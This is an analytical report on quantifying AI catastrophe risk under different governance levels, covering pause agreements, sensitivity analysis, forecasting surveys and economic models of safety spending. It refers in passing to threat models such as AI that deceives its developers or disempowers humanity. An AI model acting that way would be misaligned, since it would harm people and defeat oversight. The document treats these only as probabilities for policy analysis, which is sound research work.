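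A governance level that describes only one country's rules is therefore incomplete. "American risk cap" needs at least two rows, one where China races and one where it doesn't. If the model is right, the cap lowers risk by 10 points when China doesn't race and raises it by 17 when China does, so it reduces overall risk only if the chance that China races is below about 37%. The age limit lowers or raises risk by 7 points in the same two cases, so its threshold is 50%. These thresholds assume that China's choice doesn't depend on American policy. An author who thinks American restraint would change Chinese behaviour needs a separate probability of a Chinese race for each American policy.

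Risk is lowest in the rows where the rival also pauses. Gan finds a global risk of 27% if both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, about 7% if they pause for 24 months, and 2.3% for 36. These figures also assume that the first arrival ends the danger. If both takeoffs must run to completion, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk, mostly because the rival's safety research is slower.

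### Plan A and how long an agreement lasts

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out such an agreement as its Plan A. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if there is no deal.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the deal could work between countries that expect each other to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and keep them in data centres that both sides can audit. China might accept because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the files that contain a trained model. The authors who gave numerical weights put only 3 to 15%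 on Plan A.

Gan shows that an agreement between the two countries to pause may weaken even if both keep their word, because their compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although its visible gap with the leader would not have changed.

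Gan calculates when deterring cheating becomes too expensive. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. If a cheater is caught in time, the open race follows, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. A country will pay at most 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 for inspections, because above that it would prefer the race. At Gan's assumed prices, 1.5 buys inspections that take 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of detection. The time the follower needs to catch up drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, after which neither country would pay enough to deter the other from cheating.

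How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the cost of inspections. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. Gan says the payoff values aren't based on evidence, so the 18.9 months shouldn't be read as a forecast. But Plan A's pause lasts five years, and the underlying problem would remain with other payoffs. Joint control over chips might be the plan's best answer to this problem, because compute in the model doubles every six months regardless of any treaty.

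The danger of AI also affects whether the agreement holds. In another version, Gan replaces the risks in his payoffs with those from the simulation. With a full-speed risk of 75%, countries can sustain an agreement from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a full-speed risk of 25%, they can't sustain one beyond month 0.1, because avoiding the race is worth too little to justify inspections. The level of danger is therefore a common cause, as in the earlier example of hard and easy problems.

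### A row for agreements that collapse

A failed agreement might leave the world worse off than no agreement. The AI Futures Project itself notes that an international slowdown could build up "dry tinder", large amounts of compute that nobody is using to develop capabilities, and that takeoff could be very fast once the deal dissolved. Under Gan's equations, if a pause at the start of takeoff collapsed after two years, companies would have 16 times as much compute, and takeoff would last about 6.5 months instead of 18.

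His model can't show whether the faster race would be more dangerous. Its step hazard is the same whether a gain takes a week or a year, and everything people learned during the pause still protects them. In the model, a deal that fell apart after a year would therefore have the same result as a 12-month pause that ended on schedule, a 27% risk instead of 80%. Someone who thinks hurried companies skip tests, or that a broken treaty makes governments more hostile, would expect a much worse result.

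A conditional probability table therefore needs a separate row for collapse. Averaging it into "strong governance" would hide it from readers, and "weak governance" doesn't account for the compute stockpile. The invented table from the start of this report gave strong governance a weight of 15% and a risk of 5%. Suppose a third of those cases collapse, with an invented risk of 50%.

| Governance level (invented example) | Weight | Risk of catastrophe | Weight times risk |
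|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 15.00 points |
| Moderate | 35% | 15% | 5.25 points |
| Strong, and it holds | 10% | 5% | 0.50 points |
| Strong at first, then collapsed | 5% | 50% | 2.50 points |
| All levels | 100% | | 23.25 points |

The overall risk rises from 21% to 23.25%, but the effect on a campaign's value is larger. A campaign can only produce an attempt at strong governance, and the average risk after an attempt is now two thirds of 5% plus a third of 50%, or 20%. Moving 10 points of weight from weak governance to such attempts therefore lowers the overall risk by 1 point, compared with 2.5 points in the original table. If more than 25/45, or 56%, of attempts collapsed, the campaign would increase the risk.

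The AI Futures Project responds with a proposal it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, both sides' chips would be destroyed, so neither could race ahead with a stockpile. In Gan's model, returning compute to its level at the start of the pause would bring the takeoff back to 18 months. The threat might also make collapse less likely, since a country that planned to cheat would expect to lose the hardware it needed. Both benefits depend on the two governments destroying the chips during a crisis and on neither having hidden many. The project considers the mechanism less important for purely American rules, which it expects to last only a limited time.

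## How far the result moves when the inputs change

Adding a row for collapsed agreements cut the value of the invented campaign by more than half, from 2.5 points to 1. Authors can look for such weak spots with a **sensitivity analysis**, changing the inputs one at a time or together to see how far the result moves. Some inputs greatly affect the overall risk without affecting the value of governance.

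### One entry at a time

The original invented table assigned weights of 50%, 35% and 15% to weak, moderate and strong governance, with risks of 30%, 15% and 5% respectively. Changing one row's risk moves the overall risk by that change times the row's weight. The last column below shows how much the overall risk would fall if a campaign moved 10 percentage points of weight from weak to strong governance.

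| Change to the invented table | Overall risk | Gain from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 2.5 points |
| Weak governance: 30% to 40% | 26% | 3.5 points |
| Moderate governance: 15% to 25% | 24.5% | 2.5 points |
| Strong governance: 5% to 15% | 22.5% | 1.5 points |
| Every risk 10 points higher | 31% | 2.5 points |
| Every risk doubled | 42% | 5 points |
| 10 points of weight from moderate to weak | 22.5% | 2.5 points |

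The strong row has little weight, so raising its risk by 10 points adds only 1.5 points to the overall risk. But the same change cuts the campaign's value by 40%. An author who tested only the overall risk would conclude that the strong row hardly matters and might not estimate it carefully.

Someone who adds 10 points to every row is much more worried about AI but has no stronger case for governance, because that case depends on the gap in risk between weak and strong governance. The level of risk limits the gap, since strong governance can't remove more risk than there is under weak governance. Doubling every risk also doubles the gap, so greater pessimism strengthens the case for governance only if governance would reduce some of the added risk.

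### Changing everything together

Analysts use random sampling, often called Monte Carlo simulation, to see what happens when several inputs are wrong at once, which testing one input at a time can't show. They give each input a range, draw a value from each range, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times.

Suppose the risk is between 20 and 40% under weak governance, 5 and 25% under moderate governance, and 0 and 10% under strong governance, with every value in each range equally likely. The range that contains the middle 90% of results then depends on whether the three risks vary independently.

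| How the three risks vary | Overall risk | Gain from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 15 to 27% | 1.45 to 3.55 points |
| All high or all low together | 13 to 29% | 2.05 to 2.95 points |

When the risks in the two rows rise and fall together, the overall risk is less certain but the gain from the campaign is more certain, because an error that affects both rows partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. This happened in the Delphi panelists' paired answers. A generally gloomy expert's table may therefore be a better guide to the value of governance than to the danger of AI.

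### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates applied sampling to Carlsmith's chain of premises. He entered the essay in the Future Fund AI Worldview contest. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, had asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, was to escape control and cause a catastrophe once invented. The fund's own central estimate was 15%, and it gave 3% as an example of an answer that would greatly change its priorities. The essay later won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, although Schukraft says in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

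Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted the questions from Carlsmith's premises, and each is conditional on the statements above it being true.

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
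| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of all six | 18.7% |

When respondents were asked directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2%, reasonably close to the product. But they disagreed widely. For example, their estimates of the probability that AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone ranged from below 10% to above 90%.

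To include this disagreement, Bates borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no signs of aliens. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers, and repeats the process 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their ordinary mean was 9.65%. The headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean, calculated on the odds, which gives very low results much more weight.

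Low results are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one when the answers are multiplied. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, and then replacing another with 100% raises it only to 1.3%.

Bates thinks the spread of results matters more than any average. In a comment under the essay, Bates compares the problem to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. A sensible owner would rewire or sell the dangerous house and do almost nothing about the safe one, so a plan designed for a 10% risk suits neither. Similarly, if AI is very dangerous, people might give up much of its economic benefit to stay safe. If the risk is low, they might rely mostly on trust and respond if trouble came, as they do with natural pandemics. The essay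 recommends finding out which world we live in, starting with whether people could contain a misbehaving AI.

### Which average a decision needs

One commenter objected that 1.6% contradicts the survey, because multiplying the respondents' answers gives a much higher risk. The commenter argued that Bates must therefore believe either that most respondents are wrong or that the risk is well above 1.6%. Bates replied that most respondents are wrong, because they gave single figures where they should have been uncertain. Bates argued that this uncertainty doesn't cancel out, because low values pull a product down more than high values pull it up.

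This explains why low results are so common, but it doesn't justify a lower mean. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however wide the ranges are. Bates confirmed this in another reply by multiplying the ordinary means of the six answers, which gave 9.74%, close to the 9.65% from sampling. So the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of averages. The survey table uses geometric means of odds, and their product is 18.7%. Using ordinary means instead gives about 9.7%, and taking a geometric mean of the sampled results gives 1.6%.

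The commenter who raised this objection also pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

A decision about expected loss needs the ordinary mean. The expected loss is the sum, over the possible risks, of each risk times its probability times the size of the loss, which equals the mean risk times the loss. Suppose the risk of losing $100 is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A precaution that costs $15 and fully prevents the loss is worth buying, because the expected loss is $25. Someone who relied on the 9% figure would put the expected loss at $9 and refuse it.

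The geometric mean is useful for some purposes, such as combining several forecasters' estimates of one event, and Bates had only a weak preference for it here. But the choice of mean greatly changes the estimated benefit of governance. If a policy removed a tenth of the risk in every simulated world, the arithmetic mean would fall by 0.97 percentage points and the geometric mean by about 0.16. Much of this difference comes from the most dangerous worlds. The 5% of worlds with a risk of 50% or more contribute at least 2.5 of the 9.65 percentage points in the arithmetic mean.

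### Respondents who disagree about everything

Sampling each answer separately also mixes answers from people with different views. A commenter imagined an optimist who answers 10% to all six questions and a pessimist who answers 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random mostly produces combinations that neither of them believes, and the mean falls to 2.6%.

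The real survey shows a milder version of this effect. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean was 17.3%, nearly twice the mean from random mixing, and the geometric mean was 2.3%. The essay calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Bates thought the effect was tolerable in a study with this much uncertainty. That is fair for the shape of the distribution, but less so when the effect would double a budget.

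The headline figure also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk worlds were still common, but far fewer worlds had a very low risk.

The survey can't show whether governance would help in the dangerous worlds. Suppose a quarter of experts are sure aligned AI is easy to build and the rest are sure it is nearly impossible. How hard alignment is might be a fact of nature, which no policy could change. But a commenter from the Future Fund's parent foundation noted that it might depend on who can build AGI. Large developers with safety teams might find alignment easy, while smaller groups without them might fail. Restricting who can build AGI would then make the safe worlds more likely. The sampled results would look the same in both cases, so a high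 chance of a low-risk world doesn't mean governance has little value.

### Why one simulation gives such a narrow range

Sampling can also make an estimate look very certain. In a preprint posted in June 2026, researchers applied it to a fault tree, the kind of diagram used in the 1975 reactor study. They estimated a 12.8% chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of only 11.3% to 14.4%. They attribute the narrow interval to "model consistency".

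The tree contains six threats, such as AI that improves itself rapidly, AI that deceives its developers, and people who misuse AI. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it, each with a chance of failing. For deception, the central values are a 20% starting probability and failure rates of 60, 50 and 45%, which multiply to 2.7%. The six threats' probabilities add up to about 12.4%. The researchers then drew a value for every input from a range, and repeated this 1,000 times.

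The result is narrow because of two choices they made before running the simulation. They gave every barrier a range of only 10 points either side of its central value, although they often admit in their notes that they inferred the figure and that no source states it. They also drew all the inputs independently. With these inputs, the standard deviation for a single threat is about a fifth of its mean. Across six threats, high draws for some offset low draws for others, so the standard deviation of the total is less than a tenth of its mean.

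The next table recalculates the result from the preprint's own ranges.

| Assumption about the inputs | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|
| Independent draws, 90% interval (the published result) | 11.3 to 14.4% |
| All inputs high or low together, 90% interval | 6.4 to 23.5% |
| Every input at its lowest or highest value | 4.3 or 30.1% |

If the inputs move together, the interval is more than five times as wide. This seems a better assumption for at least some of them. For example, techniques for keeping AI aligned are a barrier against three of the six threats, and if they fail against one, they will probably fail against the others. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed independence and that failures could be correlated. Their interval describes how the result varies within the ranges they chose, so it can't show whether those ranges are right. Bates deliberately ran a similar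 test, changing Carlsmith's probabilities by at most 1%, and the simulation returned almost exactly the original estimate.

The preprint also varies its inputs one group at a time. Changing the starting probabilities of all six threats moves the risk between about 8.2 and 17.9%, while changing the effectiveness of international governance moves it by only 5 or 6% of its value. The governance effect is small partly because the preprint tests only failure rates between 45 and 65% and counts controls on computing power and the licensing of advanced AI as separate barriers. The table below applies the preprint's central values to wider definitions of governance.

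| Barriers counted as governance | Risk if they work as well as tested | Risk if they work as badly as tested | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| International frameworks, failing 45 to 65% of the time | 11.6% | 13.3% | 1.6 points |
| International frameworks, failing never or always | 8.0% | 16.1% | 8.1 points |
| International frameworks, compute controls and licensing, failing never or always | 4.2% | 32.7% | 28.5 points |

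The 28.5-point gap between perfect governance and complete failure is an upper limit within this model, because neither extreme is realistic. The size of the gap depends on what counts as governance and on the range tested, far more than a reader would guess from the published interval.

The preprint's expected severity score of 1.85 out of 10 mostly reflects the chance that people never lose control, and is a poor measure of how bad things would be if they did. The researchers describe the score as "conditional on" losing control and take it to mean that safeguards would keep the average outcome fairly mild. However, their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, above the top of the scale because several of the consequences can happen at once.

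### Superforecasters and experts

Both simulations leave out how much the answer depends on whom you ask. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Hadshar, writing with the tournament's organisers, reports these median forecasts for 2100:

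| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among those who answered a follow-up survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction, if AGI exists by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 1% | 6% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI differ by a factor of more than five. Their estimates for catastrophe from all causes differ by a factor of about two, at 9% and 20%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap on AI. When respondents to the follow-up survey were told to assume AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was still six times the other group's.

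The groups also disagreed about whether regulation would succeed, so their forecasts already include different guesses about governance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% under weak governance and 1% under strong governance. The experts' 12% forecast would then imply a 79% chance of weak governance, and the superforecasters' 2.13% would imply 8%. Both groups would see a 14-point gap in risk, so they would expect the same benefit from making strong governance one percentage point more likely. If they instead agreed about how likely weak governance was but disagreed about the risk at each level, their gaps would differ. The tournament didn't ask for forecasts at each governance level, so we can't use its results to distinguish between these explanations.

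Hadshar and the organisers report that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they may have thought work on AI was more underfunded. Open Philanthropy gave the tournament report a separate $75,000 prize and called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

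A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. A policy that removed a tenth of the risk would therefore lower it by 2 percentage points on the worried group's estimate and by 0.012 points on the sceptics'. No range in the June 2026 preprint is nearly as wide as this difference.

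Newer evidence on accuracy doesn't settle the dispute. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it most. That is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did, but expecting it sooner would not make the groups agree on the risk. Even when superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1%, half of what the experts had estimated without that assumption.

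The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a new panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute also asks in the same survey when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. These are separate forecasts, so to estimate a risk gap, the panel would also have to say how likely a catastrophe is with such a restriction and without one.

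## From risk reduction to a budget for governance

Even if forecasters agreed on the risk of catastrophe with and without a restriction on AI models, a government would need two more numbers to decide what the restriction is worth. It would have to know how much more likely its money makes the restriction, and how large a loss the restriction might prevent. The most a programme is worth is then

weight shifted × risk gap × loss avoided.

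In the original invented table, the gap between weak and strong governance is 25 points. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A programme that shifts 1 point of weight from weak to strong governance is worth

0.01 × 0.25 × $100 trillion = $250 billion.

If the gap is half as large and the programme shifts a tenth as much weight, the programme is worth 0.001 × 0.125 × $100 trillion = $12.5 billion. Together, these changes divide the budget by twenty, though neither would look odd in a published estimate.

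### What the table leaves out

A conditional probability table supplies only one input to the budget, the difference in risk between levels of governance, and that difference must be the one that would result from imposing each level. In the earlier example of competent and incompetent societies, a budget based on ordinary conditional probabilities would be more than four times too large.

Estimating how much money improves governance requires separate evidence. An analyst could look at what earlier campaigns for safety laws cost, how many succeeded, whether the laws would have passed anyway and whether anyone enforced them. This evidence will rarely be precise enough. At $250 billion per point of weight, a $1 billion programme breaks even if it shifts 0.004 points, which is a 1 in 25,000 chance of turning weak governance into strong. No analyst could distinguish a 1 in 25,000 chance from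 a 1 in 250,000 chance by studying past campaigns, but the programme is worth $1 billion in the first case and $100 million in the second.

A programme's average effect can also hide waste. Suppose the first $50 billion shifts 0.8 points of weight and the next $50 billion shifts 0.15 points. The whole programme costs $100 billion and is worth $237.5 billion, but the second half costs $50 billion and is worth only $37.5 billion, so the government should stop after the first $50 billion.

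The loss has to match the definition of catastrophe behind the risk gap. With the Delphi panel's 10-point gap for dangerous capabilities and a loss that only just reaches its $100 billion threshold, a point of weight would be worth 0.01 × 0.10 × $100 billion = $100 million. Extinction would be a far larger loss. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, or 34 times the $100 trillion loss in the earlier example. Combining the panel's 10-point gap with the loss from extinction would give an enormous budget that neither source supports.

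### What share of GDP to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the value of a life to work out how much a country should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. He compares the problem to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He treats the comparison as only suggestive, because few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

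His model contains one typical person, who divides income between consumption and safety. The danger strikes once, after a period of several years, and spending during that period lowers the risk according to the formula

risk = risk that nothing can remove + removable risk × e^(−a × spending).

The number a describes how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, because less removable risk is left.

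| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger strikes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the main case, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then draws the inputs at random 10 million times. The best share averages 8.1% of GDP, and is at least 1% in about two thirds of the draws and zero in a third. He concludes that spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most cases, even for people who place no value on future generations.

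The model does not represent governance separately. Governance could only enter through the two inputs that describe what spending achieves, which merge the effect of money on governance with the effect of governance on risk. Jones assumes both inputs rather than estimating them from any past programme, and much of the answer depends on them. In his formula, making either input five times smaller in the main case lowers the best share to zero. The formula also fits laws poorly, because a licensing rule may cost the government little and companies a lot, or achieve a great deal for almost nothing.

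The 15.8% also appears too high given Jones's own inputs. He calculates that a person who values life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of US GDP per person. Someone who would pay at most 12% a year to remove the whole risk should not pay 15.8% a year to remove a third of it. The discrepancy seems to arise because the formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of reduced consumption as one.

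The next table, which is not Jones's, solves his equation again with the cost counted in all ten years.

| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP, according to Jones | Best share with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0% |
| Risk of extinction is 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
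| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk of extinction is 5% | None given | 8.3% |
| Risk of extinction is 10% | None given | 15.8% |

In the corrected main case, the first dollar of spending buys safety worth about 42 cents, so the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk passes about 2.4%. Jones called his starting risk of 1% conservative and cited a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10%, depending on the question. Heavy spending could still be right for someone who accepts those estimates, but a 1% risk would no longer justify it.

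These calculations use the March 2025 draft. Jones kept the conclusion about 1% of GDP in the abstract of the book chapter version. He doesn't claim much precision. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he can't give the exact right number.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones assumes that powerful AI will arrive. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether people should build it at all, given that it might make them very rich or kill them. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and compares two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy and either causes extinction at once, with probability p, or makes consumption grow by 30% a year forever.

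The planner adds up well-being over time in each future, giving each year about 3% less weight than the year before. Extinction counts as zero. Building AI is then worthwhile if (1 − p) times the well-being in the fast-growing future exceeds the well-being in the slow-growing one. The highest acceptable risk is

p = 1 − (well-being with slow growth ÷ well-being with fast growth).

The answer depends mostly on **risk aversion**, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so endless growth is worth a great deal. With a risk aversion above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and total well-being has a ceiling. A person already near that ceiling would gain little from more growth compared with what they would lose by dying.

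Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which fits most studies of individual behavior. At that value, they find that the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% with a risk aversion of 1, and with 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's choices about saving and consumption may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat a risk of extinction.

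The model also needs a level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death, an input that matters almost as much but gets far less attention. The model gives the published limits only if people today consume about 47,000 times that level, as if they consumed about $47,000 a year and life were worth living on anything above about $1 a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the greatest well-being that consumption could give them, so they would refuse almost any risk for more. The last column of the next table shows the solutions to the same equations with the level set 1,000 times higher, at about $1,000 a year.

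| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk with the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

In the preferred case, the limit rises from 0.28% to 9.1%. Both figures are far below what Greenblatt expects under Plan D, but they would lead to very different policies.

Governance enters this model only through the probability of extinction, which Growiec and Prettner divide into four parts. For extinction to occur, AI that can do all human work must arrive, take over important decisions, and be either misaligned from the start or impossible to correct when its goals later turn out to be wrong. A ban would lower the first probability and safety research might lower the third, but the model treats all four as given.

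A governance table can still be combined with these limits. If catastrophe in the invented table means extinction, the risk of extinction is 30%, 15% or 5% under weak, moderate or strong governance. A planner with a limit of 0.28% would not build AI at any of these levels, and a second planner with a limit of 45% would build it at all of them. A third planner with a limit of 9.1% would build it only under strong governance. Better governance therefore changes only the third planner's decision, although it would still save lives in the second planner's case.

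Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody could stop AI development. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in their scenario grows so fast that it makes up for this eightfold cut in about seven years. With the higher level of $1,000 a year, the planner would still give up about 75%.

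They conclude from such figures that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Their calculation shows that complete safety would be worth a huge amount, but it doesn't estimate how much safety a given sum would buy, so a government can't use it to choose between spending $1 billion and $100 billion. That choice depends on how much the next dollar would reduce the risk, which Jones assumes and they leave out.

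### When delay pays

Both models above include the harm from AI but not the harm from doing without it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes both, and considers only the interests of people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing, waiting for it to become safer would also lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

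He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if nothing goes wrong. The second figure is how long people would live if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. This limit is based only on average length of life, and many people would refuse a 97% chance of dying soon even if it came with a higher life expectancy. The limit also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 years left, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

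The choice is usually between launching now and launching later. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His formula for the best wait, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m + r)/(m − n)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work lowers it, m is today's yearly death rate of 1/40, and n is the death rate of 1/1,400 after a success. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The next table applies it to a starting risk of 50%.

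| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Delay is worthwhile when the starting risk is high and safety work makes good use of the time. If progress is very slow, too many people die while waiting for too little improvement, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done and a short delay is enough. The risk at launch is surprisingly high in the second row because, after 8.8 years, each further year of waiting loses more expected life through ordinary deaths than it saves through safer AI. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died by then.

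Governance could change either the length of the wait or the rate of safety progress. Suppose again that the starting risk is 50%. Launching at once gives an average of 700 more years of life. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, waiting 8.8 years raises this average to about 774. If it removes only 1% a year, perhaps because the pause drives good researchers away or burdens them with paperwork, the same wait lowers the average to about 617. A government that secures a pause but fails to support safety research could therefore do worse than one that never intervenes.

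The assumed gain in years of life matters even more. If success adds only 20 years, the best wait with 5% yearly progress rises from 8.8 years to about 30, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 11%. Bostrom also finds that a medical breakthrough that cut deaths without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting, as would a stronger preference for the near future in most of his simpler cases. Caring about future generations could change the answer completely. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that even a very long delay may be worthwhile if it makes humanity's survival more likely.

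Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after someone builds a system that could become superintelligent. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it in a controlled setting and use its abilities to help them. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his cases, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years. Pausing too early would use up political patience before the most useful research could begin.

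He lists many other ways in which a pause could do harm:

- Development moves to less careful companies or less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security pushes AI into the military, where fewer people can oversee it.
- Governments build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and later use it for other purposes.
- Hardware keeps improving, so progress is explosive when the pause ends.
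- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever receives the benefits.

The likelihood of each problem depends on who pauses. If a leading company pauses by using up its lead, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, it needs no new authority, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer but is more likely to bring bureaucracy and military secrecy. An international ban with inspections could prevent countries from moving the work elsewhere, but Bostrom thinks it would be the hardest to end, because development could not continue anywhere.

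The budget rule needs a separate row in the table for a badly run pause, just as it did for a collapsed agreement. If a badly run pause carried a 45% risk (an invented figure), shifting a point of weight to it from weak governance would cost $150 billion. Shifting that point to a well-run pause with the 5% risk of strong governance would gain $250 billion. Bostrom gives no probabilities for his list, so we can't tell from his paper which result to expect from a real campaign.

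### What better information is worth

In a later version of his model, Bostrom lets the launch decision depend on safety tests. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, and developers run another test whenever their work has removed a fifth of the remaining risk. These tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help, because developers can launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after repeated failures. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

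The **value of information** is what a better estimate is worth because it might change the decision. Suppose a governance programme costs $200 billion and is equally likely to shift 1 point of weight in the invented table, which would be worth $250 billion, or to shift none and be worth nothing. On average it is worth $125 billion, so a government with no further information should not fund it.

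Now suppose a study could reveal in advance whether the programme would work. Half the time it would work, and the government would pay $200 billion for something worth $250 billion, a gain of $50 billion. The other half of the time the government would keep its money. The average gain is 0.5 × $50 billion = $25 billion, so that is the most the government should pay for the study.

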